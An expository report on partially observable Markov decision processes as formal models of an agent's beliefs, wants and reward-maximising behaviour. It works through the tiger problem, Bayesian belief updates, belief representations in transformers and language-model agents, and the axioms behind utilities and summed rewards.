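# Partially observable Markov decision processes as models of agents' mental states and reward-maximising behaviour

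## What a POMDP is and how its parts stand for knowing, wanting and acting

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must act without seeing the full state of the world. The agent receives observations that carry information about the state but may be misleading. It assigns a probability to each possible state and chooses actions to maximise its expected reward over time. Control theorists and operations researchers developed the model for problems such as machine maintenance, and AI researchers later applied it to problems such as robot navigation. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists have since used it as a formal theory of mental states. In this theory, the probabilities represent what the agent believes and the rewards represent what it wants.

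Explaining behaviour requires both beliefs and wants. Suppose a woman comes home, finds her pocket empty and searches the pockets of the coat hanging in the hall. She finds nothing, so she borrows her husband's phone and rings her own. The obvious explanation for her search is that she wants her phone and thinks it is probably in the coat. Changing either the belief or the want would change what she does. She would look up the taxi firm if she thought she had left the phone in a taxi, or read the kitchen clock if she only wanted to know the time. The call would make little sense if she were certain where the phone was, since ringing it only helps her locate it.

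*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library one Sunday and finds it locked. Presumably he wants a book and falsely believes that the library opens on Sundays. But he might be almost sure that it is closed and need the book so badly that he goes anyway. Or he might know that it is closed and be going to the night drop box to return a book due the next day. His walk looks the same in all three cases, partly because a strong desire can make up for a weak belief. A model has to represent both Harold's beliefs and his desires to distinguish these explanations.

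### The parts, and one step of the process

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the definition as follows, give or take notation. A POMDP has:

- a set of hidden states s, each a complete way that things could stand as far as reward is concerned (the phone is in the coat, down the side of the sofa, or in the taxi);
- a set of actions a (search the coat, search the sofa, ring the phone);
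- a set of observations o (a ringtone, silence, a lump in a pocket);
- transition probabilities T(s'|s,a), the chance that the world is in state s' next if it is in s now and the agent does a. Ringing the phone leaves it where it is;
- observation probabilities O(o|s',a), the chance of observing o when action a has brought the world to s'. A phone in the coat usually makes an audible noise when it rings, but the battery may be flat, so silence proves nothing;
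- a reward function r(s,a), which gives a number for each state and action. Searching the right place scores well, and every search costs some effort;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of each later reward, or else a time limit. Discounting by γ comes to the same thing as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the whole business stops.

"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into T, that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on earlier states or actions.

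At each step, the world is in some state s, which the agent cannot see. The agent holds a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state, and its policy maps b to an action a. The agent receives a reward r(s,a), the world moves to a new state s' with probability T(s'|s,a), and the agent makes an observation o with probability O(o|s',a). The agent then uses Bayes's rule to update b to a new belief b', given a and o, and the next step begins with b'. The agent starts with an initial belief b₀ and aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on.

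The order of observing and acting varies slightly between authors. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, has the agent observe before acting, but Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that such differences change only the form of the updating formula.

The belief update does not use the reward. If receiving a reward would reveal the state, as when a hand closes on the phone, the modeller has to include that evidence among the observations. The definition also does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that an action generally does both. For example, searching the coat may end the hunt, and if it fails, the sofa becomes a more likely location.

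A POMDP without uncertainty about the state is an ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP. Monahan borrows Ronald Howard's image of an MDP as a frog jumping from lily pad to lily pad. In a POMDP, the pond is covered in fog, so the frog doesn't know for certain which pad it is on, though it can gather some information before it jumps.

In an MDP the policy can map states directly to actions, because the agent always knows the state. This makes the mathematics much easier, but Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, point out that MDP models cannot represent a belief that differs from the true state of the world. In an MDP the woman would never have tried the coat, and Harold would have stayed at home unless he had a book to return. Using the latest observation in place of the state does not help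 much, because a robot that did so would behave identically in every corridor that looks the same. To do better, it needs some memory of what it has done and seen, which the belief state supplies.

### Origins

Histories of the model usually begin with Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Monahan credits Shiryaev and Dynkin with the first studies of how to control a random process under incomplete information, and Drake with the first explicit POMDP. Aoki was formulating similar control problems at about the same time as Åström. In the 1970s the model was part of operations research. Sondik developed algorithms for solving it, and in 1973 he and Smallwood published *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, whose running example is the maintenance of a machine with an internal condition that the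 controller can judge only from its outputs. Monahan's survey adds applications in quality control and internal auditing. In 1994 Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman's *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* introduced the model to AI researchers, who had mostly handled incomplete knowledge with logics that assumed a deterministic world. For most of this history, researchers used the model to work out what a decision maker ought to do. The 2011 paper on Harold instead used a POMDP in reverse, inferring mental states from actions, and its three authors knew of no earlier attempt to explain people's joint judgements of belief and desire this way.

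### The tiger problem

The 1994 and 1998 papers use the same small example. An agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a large reward is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Listening carries a small penalty, and the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side otherwise.

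| | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for opening the left door | −100 | +10 |
| Reward for opening the right door | +10 | −100 |
| Reward for listening | −1 | −1 |
| Chance that a listening agent hears the tiger on the left | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Listening does not move the tiger. In both papers, opening a door resets the problem, so the tiger goes behind one of the two doors at random and the agent has to choose again, indefinitely. From here on, this report uses a simpler variant in which the task ends, with no further rewards, as soon as the agent opens a door. The agent then has to locate the tiger only once, and discounting is unnecessary, so γ can be 1.

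With two states, a belief state can be written as a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left, which starts at 0.5. Opening a door at that point would gain 10 half the time and lose 100 half the time, for an average of −45. Listening loses only 1. The example shows how beliefs and wants combine so well because listening loses far less than opening the wrong door.

### Reading the parts as mental states

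Roughly, the belief state b stands for what the agent knows, the reward function r for what it wants, and the policy for how it is disposed to act.

A belief state represents the agent's degree of confidence in each possibility, so it is loose to call it what the agent "knows". Philosophers usually hold that nobody can know a falsehood, whereas a belief state can put a probability of 0.97 on the wrong door. Kaelbling and colleagues already described it as the agent's subjective probability. They wanted degrees because someone who is fairly certain of the combination to a lock may well try it before looking it up. A scheme with only "known" and "unknown" can't represent being fairly certain.

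Rewards represent what the agent wants, what it wants to avoid, and how much effort its actions take. The −100 in the table measures how much the agent minds the tiger, not a payment that anyone makes. A second agent facing the same doors with the same beliefs, but with a penalty of only 5, would be right to take more risks, given what it wants.

A policy specifies what the agent would do under every belief it might hold, including those it never does hold. It is therefore a disposition, not a record of behaviour or a fixed list of steps. For example, an agent can follow the same policy, "listen until at least 95% sure, then open the safer door", on every occasion and still vary in how long it listens and which door it opens.

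People ordinarily suppose that what someone sees affects what she believes, and that her beliefs and wants together produce what she does. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues treat the POMDP as a formal version of this everyday psychology. The observation probabilities represent perception, Bayes's rule represents inference, and maximising expected reward represents planning.

Treating the parts of a POMDP as knowing, wanting and acting is a modelling choice. An engineer can solve the tiger problem for a robot without supposing that the robot fears anything. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) explain that the hidden states and rewards need not physically exist, because they belong to an interpretation that someone places on a system. They adopt Bayesian beliefs and reward maximisation because these allow precision, and they state that they are not arguing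 that all agents are rational or that all agents have beliefs and goals. Their paper and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) are both inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent.

Agents can also be modelled in other ways. Levine discusses the reward maximiser alongside active inference, a model from theoretical neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive. The POMDP is clear, but it makes strong assumptions that people do not always satisfy: that the agent updates its beliefs exactly as Bayes's rule requires, that all its wants fit on one numerical scale, and, in most applications, that those wants stay fixed while its beliefs change.

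### The world, the agent's model of it, and the observer's model of the agent

Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the planner has a complete and correct model of the world, so the T and O that govern what actually happens are also the ones the agent uses to revise its beliefs. Under this assumption, the belief state gives the true probability of each state, and Cassandra and colleagues could say that the agent cannot delude itself into believing that it is in a good state.

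This assumption may be reasonable for an engineer with a well-tested robot, but it is too strong for a theory of minds. An ordinary belief state can handle an agent being wrong about where the tiger is. But an agent can also be wrong about how the world works, and then its beliefs go wrong even if it reasons perfectly. So the transition and observation probabilities that the agent assumes, its internal model, must be represented separately from the true ones. Levine's example is a drone that follows its map correctly but delivers a pizza into highway traffic, because the map mislabels the highway as the destination. The neuroscience paper *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) uses the phrase "rational but not optimal" for animals that choose well given a flawed internal model.

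An experimenter watching the agent has a model of the agent, separate from the agent's own model of the world. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) uses φ for the parameters that govern the world and θ for the agent's own parameters, which include its assumptions about the world and its rewards. In the paper's simulated foraging task, food appeared in one box with a probability of 0.15 per time step, but the agent assumed 0.2. The experimenter has to estimate θ from the agent's observations and actions, without seeing its beliefs.

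Confusing these levels can lead to badly wrong conclusions about what an agent wants. Suppose that an agent in the tiger problem believes its hearing is perfect. It listens once, hears the tiger on the left, and opens the right door, expecting a reward of 10. There is actually a 15% chance that the tiger is behind that door, so opening it is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average.

An observer who knows that hearing is 85% accurate, and assumes the agent knows this too, will think the agent is reckless. At that accuracy, a reward maximiser would stop after one listen only if the penalty for the tiger were about 4 or less, so the observer infers that the agent hardly minds tigers. But the penalty in the agent's reward function is still 100, and the observer has instead misjudged how accurate the agent believes its hearing to be.

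## How belief states represent what an agent knows

How much a growl should change the agent's belief depends on how accurate the agent thinks its hearing is. The agent calculates this change with the belief update, which Levine splits into two steps. The agent first works out how its action has probably affected the world, then takes the new observation into account.

### The two-step update

Suppose the agent holds the belief b, takes action a and observes o. It begins by pushing b through the transition probabilities, which gives a predicted belief b̄:

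b̄(s') = Σₛ T(s'|s,a) b(s)

For each state s', the sum collects every way the world could have got there, weighted by how likely the agent thought each starting point was. The agent then multiplies each predicted probability by the chance of observing o in that state, and divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

b'(s') = O(o|s',a) b̄(s') / Σₓ O(o|x,a) b̄(x)

This is Bayes's rule with the predicted belief as the prior. The divisor is the probability the agent assigned to o before observing it, so a small divisor means the observation was surprising.

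In the tiger problem, listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged and only the growl changes it. If the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, a growl on the left gives "tiger on the left" a weight of 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and "tiger on the right" a weight of 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing 0.425 by the total of 0.5 gives a new belief of 0.85. A second growl on the left gives weights of 0.7225 and 0.0225, and a belief of about 0.97. If the second growl comes from the right instead, both weights are 0.1275 and the belief returns to 0.5.

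Each growl heard on the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is there by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each growl heard on the right divides them by the same factor. The belief therefore depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than from the other. When one side leads by three growls, the probability that the tiger is there is about 0.995. A larger lead brings the probability closer to 1, but it never reaches 1.

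The prediction step matters when actions change the state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a row of four squares. The agent recognises the third square, its goal, when it arrives there, but the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays put. The agent is equally likely to start in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. Prediction gives the four squares probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. Not seeing the goal rules out the third, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east with no sign of the goal, the probability of the last square is 0.74. The agent can largely work out where it is, even though three squares look the same, because it also knows which moves it made.

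### Why the agent can forget its history

The belief state b is a sufficient statistic for the agent's history, so once the agent has b, no further detail about what it did and saw would help it to predict or choose. The agent can calculate everything it needs for planning from b. The expected reward of an action is Σₛ b(s) r(s,a), the probability of the next observation is the divisor in the update, and the next belief depends only on b, a and o. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore offer the same prospects under any plan. An agent that has heard one growl on each side has lost 2 units of reward by listening, but its prospects are now the same as those of an agent that has heard nothing. A modeller can therefore treat a POMDP as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs.

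An agent that records less than its full belief generally loses information. Kaelbling and colleagues consider keeping only the most probable state, but then beliefs of 0.51 and 0.97 would look the same, although only the second justifies opening a door. In some problems a cruder record is enough. The best policy for their repeating version of the tiger problem needs only a counter of how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. Such an agent never calculates a probability, although someone who knew the problem could calculate one from the counter.

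Whether a belief state is sufficient for choosing actions also depends on the agent's goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider agents that want to succeed at least once and gain nothing from a second success. Suppose such an agent has a 0.9 chance of succeeding on its first step. Success puts it in environment X and failure puts it in environment Y, but it cannot tell the two apart. Action A would then bring success in X, and action B would bring success in Y. Bayes's rule gives X a probability of 0.9, yet the agent should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. McGregor and colleagues show that the agent can still act on an updated belief if it updates as though it had not yet succeeded, whether or not that is true. Ordinary updating works again if the modeller redefines the problem so that success can happen only once.

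### Consistent but false beliefs

An agent can perform every update correctly and still believe something false. Sometimes this is bad luck, since a belief held with probability 0.97 should be wrong 3% of the time. More systematic errors come from a wrong starting belief or a wrong internal model, and further evidence affects these two causes very differently.

Suppose somebody has wrongly assured the agent that the tiger is on the right, so the agent starts with a probability of only 0.02 that it is on the left. Two growls from the left raise this to 0.40, three to 0.79 and four to 0.95. More listening will correct any bad prior in this way except a prior of exactly 0, because multiplying 0 by anything gives 0.

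Now suppose the agent starts at 0.5 but wrongly believes that echoes make the tiger sound as if it were behind the opposite door 85% of the time. A growl on the left lowers its probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.15, and a second lowers it to 0.03. The longer the agent listens, the surer it becomes of the wrong answer, and its beliefs contain no inconsistency that would reveal the mistake. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes software that performs the update for a language model. The paper accepts that the software's guarantees fail when the model of the world is wrong, and adds that the same is true of classical POMDP planners.

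When an agent is unsure of its internal model, Levine suggests treating the unknown parameters of the transition function T as extra, unobserved coordinates of the state. The same method works for the observation function O. The agent then learns about the world and the model together through the usual belief update. Researchers call the result a Bayes-adaptive POMDP.

For example, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that its hearing is 85% accurate and that it is hearing noises unconnected with the tiger. There are now four hidden states, one for each combination of tiger position and hearing. Compare an agent that has heard two growls, both on the left, with one that has heard ten on the left and eight on the right. Both have heard two more growls on the left than on the right, so under the original model both would believe with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. With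 its hearing in doubt, the first agent's probability is 0.78, while the second's is 0.50, because such a mixed record would be very unlikely if its hearing were good. The difference between the counts is no longer sufficient once the agent doubts its accuracy, but the belief over all four states is.

This makes the belief larger, and Chattopadhayay and Halder note that the exact calculation becomes intractable unless the parameters have only finitely many possible values or the prior has a convenient mathematical form. Some uncertainty also remains however much evidence the agent gathers. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its hearing is reversed, no number of growls on the left will raise its belief that the tiger is on the left above 0.9, because reversed hearing would make a tiger on the right sound exactly like one on the left.

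### What a belief state cannot express

A belief state divides all its probability among the states the modeller has listed. Suppose there is a tiger behind each door, and growls come from both sides at random. An agent whose list contains only "left" and "right" cannot suspect this. Sooner or later, enough extra growls will come from one side by chance that the agent will be 97% confident the other door is safe. If the agent hears something that is impossible in every listed state, such as a growl from behind it, the update formula divides by zero and gives no answer. The modeller can add a "something else" state, but must then specify what the agent would observe in it, which nobody knows.

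An agent in a POMDP that is certain of something is also certain of everything that follows from it, because the probability of a statement is the total probability of the states in which it is true. For example, if the agent reads a note that gives the combination of a lock as 37 × 43, it learns the same thing as if it had read 1591, whereas a person has to do the multiplication and may get it wrong.

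Levine describes logical induction, a theory of how to assign degrees of confidence while reasoning is still unfinished. It gives every sentence of arithmetic a price, as if it were a stock, and revises the prices daily as more theorems are proved. The only requirement is that no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits. An agent could use these prices to bet on the result of a calculation before completing it. But the prices apply to sentences, whereas a belief state assigns probabilities to possible states of the world.

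McGregor and colleagues give another example of the difference between sentences and states. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both descriptions are true in exactly the same states, so no belief state can include one without the other. When McGregor and colleagues attribute a belief to a system, they claim only that it behaves consistently with that belief, not that it reasons about it. They suspect that explaining people's delays and errors would require much more mathematics.

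Exact updating also takes a lot of computation when there are many states, because the divisor is a sum over all of them. Practical systems use approximations, such as a weighted sample of states or, in variational updating, the closest belief within a simpler family. Agents with little memory may have to discard some of their observations.

### Predicting observations instead of hidden states

Some researchers would prefer to do without hidden states, which nobody observes. In 2001 Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed predictive state representations, which describe an agent's situation using only the actions it could take and the observations it could make. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability that those observations would follow if the agent took those actions. The agent keeps predictions for a few well-chosen tests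 and can use them to calculate the prediction for any other test.

In the tiger problem, one test is "listen, and hear the tiger on the left". If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, the predicted probability of hearing it there is p = 0.15 + 0.7b. This prediction starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.745 after one growl on the left. Other predictions can be calculated from p without referring to where the tiger is. For example, the probability that the next two growls both come from the left is always p − 0.1275.

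Predictions can replace belief states without loss in any finite POMDP. If the POMDP has n hidden states, there is a set of at most n tests whose predictions determine all the others by linear formulas. The agent can check its predictions directly, while it may never find out which hidden state it was in. The drawback for a theory of mental states is that Harold's belief that the library is open has to become a collection of predictions, such as "if I push the door, it will give way". Predictions also will not distinguish two states that always look the same but differ in reward, unless the modeller counts the reward as an observation.

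### Belief states inside neural networks

Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a sequence. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether small transformers learn to represent belief states even though their training data does not include the hidden states that produced each sequence. They generated the sequences with hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and emits tokens as it does so. These models are in effect POMDPs without actions or rewards. Because the researchers had designed the process, they could calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after any sequence.

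When there are three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. In one process that Shai and colleagues studied, the beliefs that can arise form a fractal within the triangle. They looked for this fractal in the network's residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. When they fitted a linear map from these vectors to the correct beliefs, the mapped vectors formed the fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the map sent every vector to the centre of the triangle. This makes it unlikely that the fitting procedure alone produced the fractal.

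Shai and colleagues also trained a network on a process that emits two random bits followed by a bit that depends on whether they differ. This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. A network could merge those states and still predict the next token, but this one kept them apart. The distances between beliefs in the network closely fit the true distances between the beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and poorly fit the distances between next-token predictions (0.31). Keeping the states apart is useful because beliefs that give the same prediction for the next token may give different predictions for a later one.

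These processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues also showed only that the beliefs can be read from the network, not whether it uses them to perform Bayesian updates. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues investigated the mechanism in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They found that the intermediate layers contain fractals closely related to, but different from, those of the ideal observer. They traced the difference to the transformer's architecture, which constrains how it updates beliefs.

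The size of a belief state is another obstacle, because the number of joint states multiplies with each independent thing the agent tracks. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent processes whose outputs were combined into each token. A belief over every combination of hidden states would need 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10, and the network's activity settled into about 10. When the team made the processes slightly dependent, separate beliefs lost some information. The networks still learned separate beliefs early in training and added dimensions only later, whereas an ideal Bayesian would have tracked the dependence from the start.

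Real text has no known hidden state, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one. He had a language model write ordinary prose while he nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions. The active direction was the hidden state, and it changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbouring direction on a ring. He then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. The best linear readout of the transformer's beliefs had an R² of 0.49 when compared with an ideal observer's beliefs. It identified the active direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

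Jerpelea also trained a control network on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, so the network could not learn the order of the ring. It still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original text. Most of the readable belief therefore came from evidence in the recent text, which the conditioning step of the update uses. Knowledge of how the hidden state moves, which the prediction step requires, added only about 0.08 to R². This difference disappeared on passages before the first switch, as expected if it came from knowing the transitions.

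Models trained on ordinary text also seem to form beliefs of this sort. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that language models that had to infer an average and a spread from a prompt encoded these estimates along smooth, curved surfaces, which a set of linear probes could read.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used a flight-booking task to examine both whether language models carry beliefs and whether they act on them. A simulated user has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. Over five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The researchers compared three versions of Google's language model Gemma-2 9B: the original, one fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and one fine-tuned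 on the user's true choices. The original matched the Bayesian assistant's recommendations at close to the chance rate of one third. The version trained on true choices matched 69% of them, and the version trained on Bayesian recommendations matched 84%.

The model learned more from an assistant's guesses, which were sometimes wrong, than from the right answers. This is probably because nobody could have worked out the right answer from the evidence available in the early rounds, whereas the assistant's guess always reflects what the evidence supports.

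Tsvilodub and colleagues could decode the assistant's beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, more accurately from the one trained on Bayesian recommendations. Inserting a different belief into those layers changed what the Bayesian-trained model recommended, which is better evidence than decoding alone that the model uses the belief. Transplanting its beliefs into the other model improved that model's recommendations, but they remained worse than the Bayesian-trained model's. Belief and choice were still only loosely linked, since how accurately the belief could be decoded in a given case did not predict how closely the model's choice probabilities would match the assistant's.

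### Belief tracking in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually works from a growing transcript of its actions and observations, which doesn't require it to maintain a belief state. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents' lapses in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. For example, an agent may read that there is a knife on the table and then keep searching for a knife. They collected 100 such lapses from agents they had trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. To measure an agent's belief, they added a yes-or-no question to its transcript and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no".

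Before the crucial action, the agents favoured neither possibility. After acting, but before seeing the result, they formed a strong and false expectation. Seeing the result weakened that expectation only slightly, so they still favoured the wrong possibility. In terms of the two-step update, they predicted badly and then barely conditioned on the observation. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. They selected cases in which the agent ignored an observation, so the measurements do not describe typical behaviour, although they also found that such neglect was common in failed attempts. When they added a description of the true situation to the transcript, the agents formed correct beliefs and succeeded more often.

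As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had agents write down what they expected to observe, compare it with what they observed, and then write a revised belief. This sometimes helped small models a lot. One with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example solutions, went from 13.7% to 45.3% on unfamiliar tasks in a simulated science laboratory. The much larger DeepSeek V3.2 gained only 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points across the test sets when it already reasoned in writing before each action, and roughly 4 to 8 points when it didn't. Some of the benefit may therefore come from written reasoning itself, whether or not it describes a belief.

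Chattopadhayay and Halder used a program instead of the language model to update beliefs. The program calculated the exact belief state and showed the model only that, without the transcript. They tested it on the repeating version of the tiger problem with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, and compared it with an agent that saw only the latest observation and another that summarised its beliefs in its own words.

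| | Success rate (40 episodes) | Average number of listens | Mean discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 80% | 0 | −12.00 |
| Belief summary in words | 80% | 0 | −12.00 |
| Exact belief state | 95% | 1.45 | 3.06 |

Both agents without an exact belief opened a door on the first turn in every episode, based on a single growl. Writing a belief summary did not change what the model did. When the model was given the exact probability, it generally listened again before choosing a door.

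The evidence for a benefit is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap between 80% and 95% is six episodes, and the confidence interval for every mean return includes zero. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the exact-belief agent again on 25 episodes, it succeeded in only 84%. They had planned to compare it with six alternatives but had the budget for only two. The four they dropped included agents that reason step by step or see their full transcript, which are the more natural comparisons.

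In a harder task with 64 hidden states, the agent had to find and exploit vulnerable computers on a network. The agent with the verbal summary had the highest mean return, 7.87, compared with −2.80 for the agent with the exact belief, but the uncertainty was too large to tell which was better. The exact-belief agent behaved more consistently than the verbal one when different histories warranted the same belief, which is what sufficiency requires. But the agent that saw only the latest observation was even more consistent, and it had the lowest return of the three. In both tasks, the program had the true transition and observation probabilities from the start, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to learn them.

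## How rewards represent what an agent wants

Suppose a treasure hunter and a zookeeper are both 97% sure that the tiger is behind the left door. The treasure hunter opens the right door, while the zookeeper, who has come to collect the tiger, opens the left one. They have the same belief state but different reward functions.

The reward depends on the hidden state and the action, not on how things look to the agent. In the tiger problem, the agent receives −100 if it opens the door with the tiger behind it, and the growls it hears carry no reward. Modellers often write r(s,a) as a weighted sum of a few features, such as money, injury and effort, where each weight represents how much the agent cares about that feature. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses this form in a POMDP. The agent's expected reward at a belief is then the same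 weighted sum, with each feature replaced by its expected amount under that belief.

An agent can therefore want something it will never observe. Suppose it opens the doors by remote control for a stranger in another building, with the same rewards as before, and never learns what happened to him. If the agent believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, its expected reward for opening the right door is still 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7. It can calculate this without learning the result. People have such wants too, as when a woman leaves money to a hospital in her will so that it can treat patients after she dies.

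### Adding rewards up over time

A reward that arrives n steps from now counts for γⁿ of its size. When γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Without discounting, endless streams of 1 and of 2 at every step would both have infinite totals, so the agent could not use the totals to choose between them.

Discounting can change how much evidence an agent gathers. With γ = 1, the best policy in the tiger problem is to listen until the agent has heard three more growls from one side than from the other. With γ = 0.8, the agent should open a door when the difference is two, because listening again gives a reward of −1 and also delays the reward of 10, which reduces its discounted value.

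Discounting future rewards by γ is equivalent to a constant chance that the task will stop, so it is unclear whether γ represents what the agent wants or what it believes. An agent with γ = 0.8 may be impatient, or it may be perfectly patient but expect a 20% chance of stopping at each step.

A constant γ also keeps the agent's preferences consistent as time passes. With γ = 0.9, the agent prefers a reward of 10 to a reward of 12 two steps later, since 12 × 0.81 = 9.72. This preference holds whether the first reward is due now or in a hundred steps. People often switch to the earlier reward as it gets close, and hyperbolic discounting describes this behaviour better.

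### From preferences to numbers

Nobody pays the −100 in the tiger problem, so the number needs some other meaning. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from choices between gambles. They considered lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and an agent that prefers some lotteries to others. Their theorem assumes that these preferences satisfy four axioms:

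- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

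An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u, giving a number to each outcome ω, such that it weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω).

The treasure hunter's rewards represent the risks she is willing to take. If treasure is worth 10 to her, walking away 0 and the tiger −100, she is indifferent between walking away and opening a door with a 1 in 11 chance of the tiger, because 10/11 × 10 − 1/11 × 100 = 0. If the highest risk she would accept were 1 in 101, the tiger would be worth −1,000 to her.

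The function u is unique up to replacing it with au + b, where a is positive. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. So a utility of 10 for one agent and 5 for another doesn't mean that the first agent wants the outcome twice as much.

The usual argument for the axioms is that violating them leaves an agent worse off. Levine gives the standard case of an agent with cyclical preferences, which will pay to trade its way around the cycle and end up poorer than it began. He suggests that competition may therefore select for agents that behave like utility maximisers. This argument supports transitivity much better than completeness, since an agent that cannot compare two options can decline to trade. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that representing all goals as rewards rules out incomparable values, possibly including justice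 and mercy. Continuity is also doubtful for someone who would not accept any risk of death, however small, for any amount of money.

An agent that likes to vary its behaviour for its own sake might prefer choosing between two actions at random to taking either one for certain. The independence axiom rules out this preference. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) allows it by applying independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own randomising.

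### From one utility to a sum of rewards

The theorem gives a utility to each complete outcome, which for an agent in a POMDP is a whole history. A POMDP adds the assumption that the utility of a history is a discounted sum of rewards, one for each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

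Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what must be true of an agent's preferences for this to hold. The four axioms are nearly enough, because one can define the reward for a step as how much it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on the whole history. For it to depend only on the current step, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference.

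Let x be a single step, here a hidden state together with an action, and let x·A be the history A with x added at the front. The axiom requires that adding x to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by some number γ(x) from 0 to 1:

u(x·A) − u(x·B) = γ(x) [u(A) − u(B)].

Bowling and colleagues state this as an agent's indifference between gambles, without using utilities. For example, when γ(x) = 1 and two histories are equally likely, the agent does not care which of them x will delay.

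If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(x) is the utility of x alone, the equation becomes u(x·A) = r(x) + γ(x) u(A). Applying it repeatedly to the rest of the history gives a sum of rewards, r(x₁) + γ(x₁) r(x₂) + γ(x₁) γ(x₂) r(x₃) + ⋯ . Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms, and they have formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

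The discount factor γ in this theorem can vary from step to step. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a γ of 0 ends the task. In the tiger problem, γ is 1 for listening and 0 for opening a door.

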